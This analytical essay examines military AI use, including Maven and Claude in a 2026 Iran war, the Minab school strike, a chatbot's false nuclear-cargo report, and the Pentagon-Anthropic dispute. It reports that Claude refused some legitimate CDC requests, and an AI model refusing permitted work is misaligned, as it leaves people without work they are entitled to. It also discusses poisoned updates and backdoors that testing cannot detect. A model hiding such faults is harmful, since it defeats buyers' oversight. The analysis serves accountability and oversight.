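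If the account is accurate, the army knew that roughly 10% of the people the system marked were marked wrongly, but because the system was opaque, it didn't know which ones. Continuing with a 20-second check was therefore a decision about how much harm to accept. A reviewer who only confirms that a target is male cannot catch a man the system has wrongly marked, and men would presumably make up most of the errors.

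The army denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict who is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said that analysts must examine each target independently. Part of the disagreement may be about wording, since a database that ranks people can serve as a list of suspects. The disagreement over how analysts review targets is more substantial. The officers had direct knowledge but spoke anonymously, the army has an interest in denying their account, and neither side has published the sample or the records of the checks.

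### Maven and Claude in the war with Iran

By the time the United States and Israel began striking Iran on 28 February 2026, Palantir's Maven Smart System did much more than recognise objects, and it included Anthropic's language model Claude. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* summarises a talk by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. He said that Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other sources into one picture of the battlefield, identified which friendly unit was best placed to strike a target, and proposed how to attack and with what munitions. Stanley was speaking at Palantir's conference, so he was unlikely to dwell on Maven's failures.

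Claude's role is harder to isolate. Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, quotes the Wall Street Journal's list of its uses: "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". Defense One (2026) cites a Washington Post report that AI tools also helped plan bombing missions and assess damage. The published accounts do not make clear whether "target identification" meant that Claude proposed a building to attack or that it summarised existing information about a building someone else had proposed. An error would have different consequences in each case.

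The most often quoted figure, 1,000 targets, has at least three meanings. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* says that US forces struck more than 1,000 in those 24 hours. Berliner Zeitung's *Palantir-KI Maven*, which retells a Bloomberg investigation, says that staff reassessed and approved more than 1,000 possible targets in the few days before the attack. If staff had approved most of the targets beforehand, the software can't have discovered them all on the first day. Much of its work may have been sorting and ranking sites already in the files.

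Kane and Chaudhry count 13,000 strikes in 38 days, or about 340 a day, and put the pace at more than double that of the opening of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes a claim that AI could turn work that used to take hours or days "into seconds". Such claims do not show how long people spent on each target. If staff reviewed 1,000 targets around the clock for four days, a single team would have had about six minutes for each, while ten teams working in parallel would have had nearly an hour.

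Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said that humans had the final say on what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. No published evidence contradicts him. But the software shaped both the options people chose from and the information they had about each one.

No test results for Maven combined with Claude are public, so outsiders cannot tell what users knew about the combined system's error rate. The department was due to first demonstrate its priority AI projects by July, but Kane and Chaudhry report that it missed the deadline and has said nothing about the projects' status.

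### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds in Minab, in southern Iran. Bloomberg's investigation put the death toll at more than 150, including at least 123 children. Early reports had put it at about 175.

The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. The main steps in the error, as The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* and Berliner Zeitung set them out from Bloomberg's findings, were these:

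| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| About 2017 | New walls and entrances separate the school from the compound |
| 2018 | Satellite pictures show a football field, assembly areas and brightly painted structures |
| 2019 | An intelligence analyst records changes at the site, in a tool separate from the main target database |
| Days before the war | The database still lists the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and this classification enters Maven with other possible targets |
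| 28 February 2026 | Two missiles hit the school |

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* draws on a separate Los Angeles Times investigation, which identified the missed note and the unconnected systems as the two central failures. The main database dates from the 1980s, still relies heavily on people typing in updates, and has never been connected to at least two other intelligence databases. Its replacement is years late. Staff reviewed the building several times over the years, but nobody corrected the entry.

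The New York Times reported that targeting officials used pictures about seven years old in which the school did not appear. That would date the pictures to around 2019, but commercial pictures already showed the new walls in 2017 and the football field in 2018. The reported age may be a rough estimate, or the officials' pictures may have been older or less clear than the commercial ones.

A wrong database entry can cause harm even when no AI is involved. In 1999 American forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, mistaking it for a Yugoslav arms agency. George Tenet, then director of the Central Intelligence Agency, told Congress that the databases used to check the target had the embassy in the wrong place, and that reviewers had not caught the mistake at any stage.

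In March 2026 Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported that early speculation blaming AI had been wrong. Bloomberg's September account, based on more than two dozen current and former officials, is compatible with this. It adds that, according to people involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry, some of Central Command's staff relied on Palantir's Maven software to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence. Berliner Zeitung says it is unclear why they expected this. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the data or for finding flaws in intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

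If so, Maven may have worked exactly as its makers intended while its users misunderstood what it did. That misunderstanding would have little to do with the difficulty of interpreting a large network's weights. A manual or a simple experiment could have shown the staff whether Maven checked the age of its sources. They could have entered 20 sites whose records they knew to be out of date and counted how many Maven flagged. If it flagged none, they could have concluded with 95% confidence that it would catch fewer than about 14% of such records, so people would have to check the records' age.

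The target passed checks by analysts, imagery specialists, target planners, lawyers, commanders and the forces that launched the missiles. Six independent checks that each caught half of all errors would let through only one error in 64. But these checks were not independent if they all relied on the same classification, just as three recognisers trained on the same pictures make the same mistakes. A lawyer who reads that a building is a Revolutionary Guard facility can judge whether such a facility is a lawful target, but has no obvious reason to ask whether the building is still a Guard facility.

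Other safeguards were weak or missing. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that the Pentagon had cut the teams that work to reduce civilian harm, and that no one from those teams reviewed the site. The Decoder describes target vetting, an optional check on the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target, but it is unclear whether Central Command used it. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He added that the targeting profession had declined over two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could hardly find people for the jobs.

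Speed may be the strongest link between AI and the strike. Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. That could have freed staff to check old records, but the time went to preparing more targets because the order was for an overwhelming first attack. The public evidence doesn't show whether a slower process would have saved the school, since earlier reviews, done without this time pressure, had also missed the error.

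None of these accounts shows that Claude proposed the school as a target or assessed its classification. The New Indian Express likewise says the reporting does not establish that any AI system independently decided to attack. The evidence does not justify blaming the language model, but the model cannot be cleared completely either, because Central Command declined to say whether AI had a role and the inquiry's report remains secret.

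After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the functions had already found some anomalies. This shows that software can help, but measuring how much would require knowing how many bad records the functions miss and how many false warnings they produce. False warnings matter because staff who see too many tend to stop reading them.

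Separate news investigations and visible changes on the ground provide fairly strong evidence about the outdated record in the Minab strike. The evidence about reliance on Maven is weaker because it comes from anonymous officials describing an unpublished inquiry. Officials may have an interest in blaming software, and Palantir in blaming data. A fact-finding mission for the UN Human Rights Council separately found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The White House dismissed the council's work.

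### The Chinese ship

CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published on 18 September 2026, describes a near miss from the previous spring. It relies on four anonymous people familiar with the episode. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* gives a detailed version.

An analyst at Special Operations Command was looking into a Chinese ship in the Middle East, using intelligence from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii. The analyst gave a chatbot information about the ship's manifest, and the chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into an intelligence report. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* says the report followed the standard official format, which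 commanders are used to trusting.

The report circulated through the military, which prepared to intercept the ship, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were getting ready to board when officials looked more closely at the intelligence. They discovered that the analyst had used a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. They called off the operation, and the ship continued its voyage.

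The second use of AI may have done as much damage as the first. A colleague who sees a claim in a chatbot's window knows where it came from and might ask which line of the manifest supports it. Once the same claim is in the standard format, it looks like the work of an analyst who has weighed several sources. Readers further up the chain had less reason to doubt it, although no one had added any evidence.

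How unlikely the claim was should also have mattered, because most detections of something rare can be false, as with the launcher classifier. If one ship in 10,000 carries nuclear components, and a chatbot flags every such ship but also one in 1,000 of the others, only about 9% of the ships it flags carry them. A 9% chance is a much stronger reason to examine the manifest more closely than to board the ship.

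Chatbots may be much less reliable than that. Kane and Chaudhry cite HalluLens, a test on which leading models gave false answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. These rates don't transfer directly to the ship, because the questions test recall of training data. The analyst supplied the material for the model to read, which usually makes the task easier.

CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or which tool the analyst used, according to Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China*. The ship's destination is also missing from the account, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Without knowing the cargo, outsiders cannot tell whether the chatbot invented the components or misread an ambiguous item, such as a pump with both civilian and nuclear uses. A human analyst could also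 misread such an item.

The retellings differ on how the tool got the intercepts, which would help to identify it. In the Indian Express version, the analyst fed the chatbot both classified intercepts and public information. Ynetnews describes a system that combined public sources with intercepts held in government databases. A tool with access to those databases would almost certainly be an approved government system. If the analyst instead pasted secret material into a commercial chatbot, the episode was also a serious security breach.

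No official has publicly confirmed the story. The Pentagon and the Pacific branch did not respond to CNN, and Central Command did not immediately respond to the news agency AFP. The many articles about the ship add little confidence because they all rely on CNN's four sources. Those sources appear to agree on the outline, including details that others in the military could dispute, such as the aircraft already in flight.

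The user's knowledge is again the weak point. The analyst apparently did not notice the error, and CNN's sources said that some analysts rely on AI answers without sufficiently checking the source material. Nothing public indicates what training this analyst had or whether the tool carried a warning. The mistake was harder to notice because no one could inspect how the chatbot had reached its conclusion, but a person could still have checked the conclusion against the manifest.

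People stopped the ship operation only after it was under way, and no account explains why they took a second look, so it is unclear whether the case counts as a success for human oversight. The safeguards worked as designed, though late, if a rule requires such a check before every boarding, but if one officer just happened to be suspicious, the next false report might get through. One source told CNN that similar errors had appeared elsewhere in the intelligence community. The Maritime Executive reported that, according to the sources, the military has no standard joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes in target selection.

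### What reaches the public

These incidents are a poor sample of how military AI performs. People have reason to tell reporters about a dramatic failure, but not about a correct summary of a manifest or an error that no one has noticed. The public record therefore contains too few successes and unnoticed errors, and the record alone cannot show which omission is larger.

Suppose two headquarters each produce 10,000 reports with a chatbot. The first makes five errors and catches them all, and one of them reaches the newspapers. The second makes 500 errors and catches none. Newspaper readers would think the second headquarters is safer, and its commander might too if nobody there checks a random sample of reports against their sources.

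How much becomes known about an error also depends on who is harmed. The Patriot incidents killed allied airmen whose governments had the aircraft, the records and a strong reason to investigate. If a system wrongly marks a man as a militant, he may die in a building that no investigator reaches, and the army may still record him as a militant. Error rates calculated from such records would be too low.

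Even a large number of known errors in the war in Iran would reveal little about how reliable the software is. If 1% of the 13,000 strikes hit the wrong thing, there were about 130 such errors, and at 0.1% there were 13. The incidents reported so far are compatible with a wide range of error rates, and any rate would still need to be compared with what people achieve without the software. That baseline is not reassuring, since The Decoder reports that some American target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old.

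A military could produce better evidence without revealing individual operations. It could draw 300 strikes at random, have people outside the targeting staff establish what each one hit, and publish the share of errors, broken down by whether software had proposed the target. Some cases would remain undecided, and investigators would have to report those separately instead of counting them as correct. Armed forces rarely publish data like this about AI in combat.

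Even the findings on Minab may stay secret for some time. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg story from October 2026, says the inquiry's report had been all but complete for months and advisers to Defense Secretary Hegseth planned to hold it back until after the elections at the earliest. A Pentagon official said the investigation was still going on. The House version of the annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it, but the deadline would not start while the Pentagon describes the work as unfinished.

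## The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over what is in a model

The inquiry into the Minab strike is still secret, but much more is public about what the Department of Defense knew about one language model it was using. In 2026 the department tried to ban Claude, Anthropic sued, and government lawyers had to file their reasons in court. Both sides made factual claims about a model that the department could run but whose internals it could not inspect, and the filings show what evidence each side had.

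Neither side was neutral. Anthropic told the court that the ban could cost it billions of dollars in 2026, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Judge*. Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the government's risk assessment, was negotiating the disputed contract at the same time. The court documents are still the best source, because each side could challenge the other's account. But court scrutiny is a weaker check than an experiment, because a judge can treat a claim as undisputed just because the other side did not answer it.

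### From a contract to two rulings

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), a ruling made without a trial, gives the fullest history of the dispute. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic received a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

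In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses", wording close to what the January 2026 strategy required in AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Relations worsened after the American raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* cites a senior official as saying that an Anthropic executive had asked Palantir about Claude's role in the raid in a way that implied disapproval. Anthropic denied discussing specific operations with its partners. According to Lin, it is undisputed that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department before the ban that the company did not object to the use in question.

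The main events of 2026 followed quickly:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gives Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses" |
| 26 February | Amodei publicly refuses |
| 27 February | President Trump orders every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate laws |
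| 26 March | Lin temporarily blocks Trump's order and one designation |
| April | A federal appeals court in Washington declines to suspend the other designation |
| 27 August | Lin rules for Anthropic on nearly all its claims |
| 25 September | The Washington court upholds the other designation by two votes to one |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks that court's full bench to rehear the case |

A supply-chain-risk designation lets the department exclude a supplier and its products from military systems. The law in Lin's case covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. She found no reasonable basis for expecting sabotage from Anthropic, and held that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it. The law in the Washington case covers manipulation by "any person", according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply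 Chain Under FASCSA*. The majority there held that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's opinions.

One designation is therefore blocked and the other is in force. On 18 November the government opposed the request for a rehearing, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The request was still pending two days later. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant it, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

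### Reliability in autonomous weapons

Anthropic's first factual claim was that frontier models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. In emails to Michael, Amodei based this on what the company had learned about its models' abilities and failure modes from training and testing them. The passages Lin quotes contain no error rates, so the public has the company's judgement without the data behind it. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but Lin records no evidence from the department that Claude was reliable enough for such weapons.

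Testing could settle this for a particular weapon in stated conditions, once officials had set a maximum error rate. If the limit were one wrong engagement in 1,000, a model that made five errors in 100 realistic trials would fail, since its true error rate would probably be between 2% and 11%. To pass, a model would need about 3,000 trials without an error, by the 3/n rule. Present methods can therefore confirm Anthropic's claim with far fewer trials than they need to refute it, but no set of trials covers all frontier models in all weapons. The department has also not published a maximum error rate, so the two sides could still disagree about the same results.

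Anthropic also had reasons other than reliability for keeping the limits. It said that dropping them would contradict its values, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address. It also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Testing could show how often that happens, but not whether the law is adequate.

### Preferences from training

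Michael's main public argument was about Claude's character. He said on CNBC that Anthropic's policy preferences were "baked into the model" and could leave troops with ineffective weapons and body armour, according to Gizmodo's *The Pentagon Claims That Anthropic’s ‘Soul’ Creates a Supply-Chain Risk*. He was referring to Claude's "constitution", a document that Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses to guide the model's behaviour.

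The general point is correct, and Anthropic does not hide it. The company trains its models to follow human values and intentions, and somebody at Anthropic has to decide what that means. Michael's conclusion about body armour needs much more evidence. He cited no flawed design, and a model trained to take strong positions on surveillance could still calculate the strength of a ceramic plate correctly.

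The contract's two limits are also separate from anything in the model's weights. Lin found that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce its usage policy on the department. If an officer had broken the policy, Claude's response would have depended on its training, and Anthropic would not have seen the request.

The best evidence that Claude's training could obstruct government work is that in 2025 Claude refused some requests from a civilian agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin gave this little weight, because the agency was using the commercial version instead of the one for national-security users, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem once it learned of it. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the D.C. Circuit majority treated the refusals as part of a reasonable case for concern.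 The refusals show that trained behaviour can obstruct legitimate work without anyone intending it. They are weak evidence of hidden bias, because an engineer can see a refusal and use another tool, but might never notice being given a slightly weaker design.

Michael said that Boeing could use Claude for commercial jets but not for fighters, because he did not trust what it might produce, according to *Anthropic’s Amodei grows up on the job* (Albergotti, 2026). Testers could look for hidden bias by giving Claude the same engineering problems, labeled once as airliner work and once as fighter work, and having engineers grade the answers without seeing the labels. If 5% of the "airliner" answers and 10% of the "fighter" answers had serious flaws, testers would need about 435 problems under each label for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rates were 5% and 6%, they would need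 about 8,200 under each label.

Such a test could find a large, consistent bias, but it could not rule out a small one or one that appears only in rare circumstances. Inspecting the model would not rule these out either, because auditors often miss even behaviours that researchers have planted. The same limits apply to every other supplier's models, and government lawyers conceded that Claude itself is no riskier than any other "black box" model. A company that publishes no constitution also trains preferences into its models, but the buyer knows less about which ones it intended. Even a published constitution describes only what the company intended, and training may not produce it.

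### Remote control

The government also claimed that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during a war. In a March filing, it called AI systems "acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and said that Anthropic might disable or alter its model if it thought the military had crossed the company's red lines, according to AFP's *Anthropic AI an 'unacceptable risk' to military, US govt says* (2026). The claim came from a four-page memo in which Michael also warned that Claude could "drift", or get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. He did not explain in the memo how Anthropic would get access to a model inside the military's systems.

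Anthropic's chief science officer and its head of public-sector work replied in court declarations that once the company hands a finished model to the Pentagon or a contractor, it cannot see users' requests, alter the model or shut it down. The weights do not change in use. The national-security version includes a program that gives requests a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the program cannot intervene. To change anything, Anthropic has to train a new model, which replaces the old one only after cloud providers and the Pentagon have tested it and the Pentagon has approved it.

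The government then changed its argument. On 17 March Michael declared that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he wrote only about the risk from new versions. In later filings, government lawyers said that the threat was a poisoned update and that real-time access was not the department's "true concern".

These declarations came from Anthropic's own staff, but the department had a strong reason to contradict them and offered no evidence that they were wrong. It could also settle the question through ordinary computer security checks, without knowing what the weights mean. Engineers can review who has permission to access the computers and whether any connection leads outside. They can also compute a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights file on delivery and recompute it every day, since changing a single weight would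 change the fingerprint. The checks would have to include the cloud companies and contractors that run some of these systems.

### Tampering after delivery and dispositions from training

A fingerprint shows that a model is the one the supplier delivered. It gives no information about what that model learned before delivery. A supplier can influence a model in three ways, and a buyer has a different defence against each:

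| What the supplier does | When | What the buyer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Alters or disables the model remotely | After delivery | Rule it out with access controls and fingerprints |
| Hides a harmful behaviour in a new version | Before delivery | Reduce the risk with tests and supervision of the training, but not rule it out |
| Gives the model preferences through ordinary training | Before delivery | Measure particular effects, but not avoid preferences altogether |

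By the summer, the government was mainly arguing about the second row. Lin answered that the department decides when to install a new version and first tests it on the kinds of task it plans to use it for. The government offered no evidence that these tests would miss a hidden fault, and it did not claim that its audit of Anthropic's software had found any sign of wrongdoing.

That was enough to decide the case in front of her, but the technical question is harder than it appears from the record. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a supplier can hide a backdoor that testing will not reveal, so the government could have made a stronger technical case than it did. Its lawyers came close at a hearing in July, where Huamani reports they argued that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department cannot evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware.

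If that is right, it is a reason to worry about every large model the department uses, including whatever replaces Claude. The government answered that it had lost trust in Anthropic in particular. At the Washington hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas was willing to set aside the idea of a kill switch because the department would still worry that "The model is unpredictable". The government's lawyer stressed the prospect of new red lines and the company's "increasingly hostile posture", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

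It is reasonable to consider trust when tests cannot exclude a hidden fault. But a company that states its limits openly and lets the customer leave has not shown that it would conceal a fault. The government's conduct also makes it harder to believe that officials had this fear, though it is not evidence about what Claude had learned. Hegseth had threatened to use emergency powers to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. The military also kept using Claude in the Iran war. Michael said this was because nobody can remove a deeply embedded system overnight.

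The D.C. Circuit majority relied mostly on the third row. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion as saying that the legal definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had argued that it had no kill switch. The majority replied that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the department cannot use systems "trapped in amber". Mondaq also reads the ruling as resting on how Anthropic trains Claude, whether or not the company has access afterwards.

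The majority was right that access controls cannot remove what a model acquired in training. The department could keep using an old version with a verified fingerprint, but that version would soon fall behind, so getting better models means accepting new weights. But every supplier shapes its models through training, so the argument applies to Anthropic's competitors too. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), asks whether a logistics company that refuses to send staff into a war zone without enough protection would also count as a supply-chain risk.

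More openness about training would help with the second and third rows. The department could ask for the instructions and data behind each version, a list of changes since the last one, and the right to send observers. It still would not know everything the model had learned, but anyone hiding a fault would have to deceive more people. Lin found no sign that officials had considered any measure short of a ban. The Washington majority thought Hegseth was entitled to make a clean break instead of examining every use of Claude.

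### Who decides that a model is fit for use

The government's case is about accountability. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, filed a brief supporting the department in Washington. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* says that decisions about war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the public, and that a supplier able to withhold or alter important technology is a risk even if it intends no sabotage. The official who spoke to Axios also raised a practical problem, saying that the two limits had large grey areas and that the department could not negotiate every use with a company. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders told him at a meeting in December that the department would need to call the company in real time for an exception. The Patriot crew in Kuwait would hardly have had time for such a call, since it had only about a minute.

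Anthropic agreed that the military makes military decisions. Amodei wrote that the company's limits came from knowing how its models behave, and he repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. Lin thought the department was free to switch suppliers, but she objected to punishing Anthropic across the whole government and telling every military contractor to stop doing business with it. In Washington, the dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation, according to Bot Mutiny.

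Anthropic and the Pentagon each have a good argument, but about different questions. The supplier will often have the most evidence about a model's failure rate at a task, because it has trained the model and seen it fail. Officials should decide how much failure to accept in a war, because they know the alternatives and answer for the deaths. Anthropic's refusal did not give officials published error rates to work with, and neither does an "all lawful uses" clause, since a model can be bad at a lawful use.

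Brianna Rosen of Oxford University argues in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* that contracts are no substitute for public rules. OpenAI accepted the "any lawful purposes" wording, but its agreement reportedly also bars its models from directing fully autonomous weapons. If so, the department accepted a limit from OpenAI much like the one it rejected from Anthropic. OpenAI's contract is not public, so outsiders cannot compare the wording.

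The ban may also affect what the department learns from its other suppliers. Thirty-eight people who work in AI told Lin that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about the risks of these systems. A supplier has a reason to keep quiet when a model isn't ready if it expects to lose its government business for speaking up. The department's testers would then have to find the problem themselves, with a smaller central office overseeing them.

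## Whether a military needs to understand a system it has tested

A military whose supplier doesn't disclose a model's weaknesses has to judge the model by its behaviour, and that may be enough. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before pharmacologists discovered how it relieves pain, and commanders send out soldiers and dogs whose minds nobody can inspect. If good results justify relying on aspirin, soldiers and dogs, they might also justify relying on an opaque model.

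### The case for reliability

In *Explainable AI in the military domain*, Wood (2024) argues that soldiers who deploy a weapon need to predict what it will do, and that they can often do so without an explanation. He starts with autonomous weapons that contain little or no AI, such as missiles that home in on radar signals. A crew has to know when such a weapon will and won't work, and training can teach them this without making them engineers. He thinks opaque models call for the same kind of knowledge.

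One objection is that an opaque system may behave unexpectedly in a new situation. Wood answers with Holland Michel's example of a drone that maps a network of tunnels. Nobody can predict exactly what the drone will do, because nobody knows what is in the tunnels. But the same is true of a soldier sent into them, and even of a simple program whose rules are all known. The commander needs to know how the drone will respond if it reaches a blocked passage, but doesn't need to know whether it will reach one.

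Wood also doubts that explanations help much during combat. Nobody reads a weapon's explanations if it operates unwatched. Officers could study them before launch, but a list of everything the weapon might meet would be too long to use, and a shorter one would be incomplete. If somebody is watching, the explanation has to be brief, and brief explanations can mislead. Wood cites a heat map showing which parts of a dog picture an image program counted as evidence for a Siberian husky. The program's map of the evidence for a transverse flute in the same picture looked almost the same. He concludes that explanations mainly help the engineers who design and repair a system. He also fears that officials will treat explainability as a formality and put less effort into training, though he offers no experiment to show that this happens.

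His example of a deadly failure is the USS Vincennes, which shot down an airliner. He blames overconfidence in the ship's combat system and a poor interface, but in Kahn and colleagues' account the crew rejected the system's correct output. In both accounts, the opacity of a trained model played no part. The case is good evidence that people can misuse a system whose workings engineers understand, but not that understanding is unnecessary.

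### Handlers instead of users

If explanations don't prepare soldiers to rely on an opaque system, the military needs another way to prepare them. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, proposes that soldiers treat the system as a handler treats a military dog. A soldier acting as handler would start working with the model while it was still in training, see its data and its mistakes, and try to trick or break it. In the field, the handler would decide whether conditions suited the system, stop a strike that looked too dangerous, and be responsible for the result. Afterwards, the handler would help technicians find faults and have a say in any retraining.

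The handler would gain a feel for when the system is likely to go wrong. Wood compares this to his experience with his own dog, Buddy, who has at least six kinds of sniffing. Wood can tell whether Buddy has found food or is looking for a place to relieve himself, but a stranger can't tell the difference.

A handler could learn a lot about the launcher classifier without reading its weights. The rule "road means launcher" was wrong for 50 of the 1,000 training pictures, and all 50 showed either a launcher off the road or another vehicle on a road. A handler who looked through the classifier's wrong answers as well as its score might notice the pattern after a dozen. One who tried to fool the classifier with a launcher in a field would probably find the weakness sooner.

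Both discoveries depend on finding out which answers were wrong. A handler in the field who never finds this out grows more confident with every uneventful day but learns nothing about roads. Familiarity alone therefore helps less than the comparison with dogs suggests, as Wood has partly conceded. In 2024 he expected a handler to predict a dog far better than an animal psychologist could. In a footnote to the later paper, he accepts that owners familiar with their pets are not always that good at predicting them, and that some technical knowledge is necessary. The most valuable part of his proposal is probably having the people who will use the system try to break it, which is a form of stress testing.

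The proposal would also be very hard to apply to a commercial language model that three million staff can use, though a military could appoint handlers for a small recogniser that it trains itself. Wood compares buying a finished AI system to buying a trained dog and expecting it to obey a stranger, but the Department of Defense buys language models that suppliers have already trained. It also wants new versions within 30 days of their release, so a handler's feel for a model could be out of date after the next update, whereas a dog may work with one handler for years.

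Knowing a machine well can also lead soldiers to endanger themselves for it. Wood repeats a report of a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a damaged robot, although such robots are meant to spare soldiers that kind of risk. He suggests pairing handlers with a program that can move from one machine to another, so that they keep the same partner if they lose a drone.

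### Where dogs and soldiers are a poor guide

A track record, whether of a dog, a drug or a model, is evidence only about conditions like those already met. People use background knowledge to predict performance in other conditions. A handler who has seen a dog follow a trail by day can expect it to do the same at night, because dogs track by smell. The handler doesn't know how the dog's brain works, but does know which cue the dog uses. Nobody knew which cue the launcher classifier used, so nobody could tell that a region with different roads would matter more than, say, a change of season.

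Some philosophers argue that extensive testing makes it less important to understand a model in detail, but Schuster and Boge note that it is unclear how to judge when the test evidence is sufficient and varied enough. Testers can't try every condition, so even with extensive testing they need some understanding of what the model responds to in order to choose the conditions that matter.

Soldiers are easier to predict than dogs, because a commander shares their senses and language and can ask whether they have done a job before. A recognition system may give no warning that a task is unfamiliar. One program for recognising missiles had 90% confidence in its answers but was right only about 25% of the time.

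The comparison is even weaker when an enemy is trying to deceive the system. People and dogs can also be deceived, but a soldier who falls for a decoy is likely to be more careful next time, while a model's weights stay the same until somebody retrains it. An opponent who captures a drone can also copy its model and try thousands of camouflage patterns on a computer until one works, which nobody can do with a captured soldier. Antibiotics are a closer comparison than aspirin because bacteria evolve resistance to them, so doctors have to keep checking that an antibiotic still works, however good its original trials were.

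Copies of a model also share their weaknesses, so a fleet of drones could work well for 99 days and all fail on the hundredth. Dogs are very unlikely to fail together like this. If 100 dogs each have a 1% chance of attacking the wrong person on a given day, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that ten or more do so that day is less than one in a million.

Wood lists this among the main differences between AI and animals, and adds that poisoned training data can corrupt a model. A traitor could also train a dog to obey a secret command, but only one dog at a time. Wood proposes tying networked systems much more closely to their handlers. That would help if the handlers could spot the failure as it happened, but a hundred handlers with the same training might all miss the same deception.

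People can also make the same mistakes as one another. The reviewers of the school in Minab relied on the same outdated record, and the Patriot crews had all learned to trust the same software. Armed forces can reduce this risk by using people with different training and sources of information. Using several models can also reduce it, but only if the models really differ.

### What the law requires

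Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires states that develop or acquire a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The article sets no maximum error rate and does not require anyone to explain how the weapon works or to publish the review. The United States and Turkey are not parties to the protocol, although American rules require legal reviews of autonomous weapons.

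The words about circumstances make a system's limits a legal question. A lawyer who saw the launcher classifier's scores for both regions could approve it for one and reject it for the other. Retraining is another problem, because Article 36 does not specify how much a model has to change before it counts as a new weapon. According to Wood, the legal scholars McFarland and Assaad think a weapon that keeps learning in the field needs a much stricter review but is not illegal for that reason alone.

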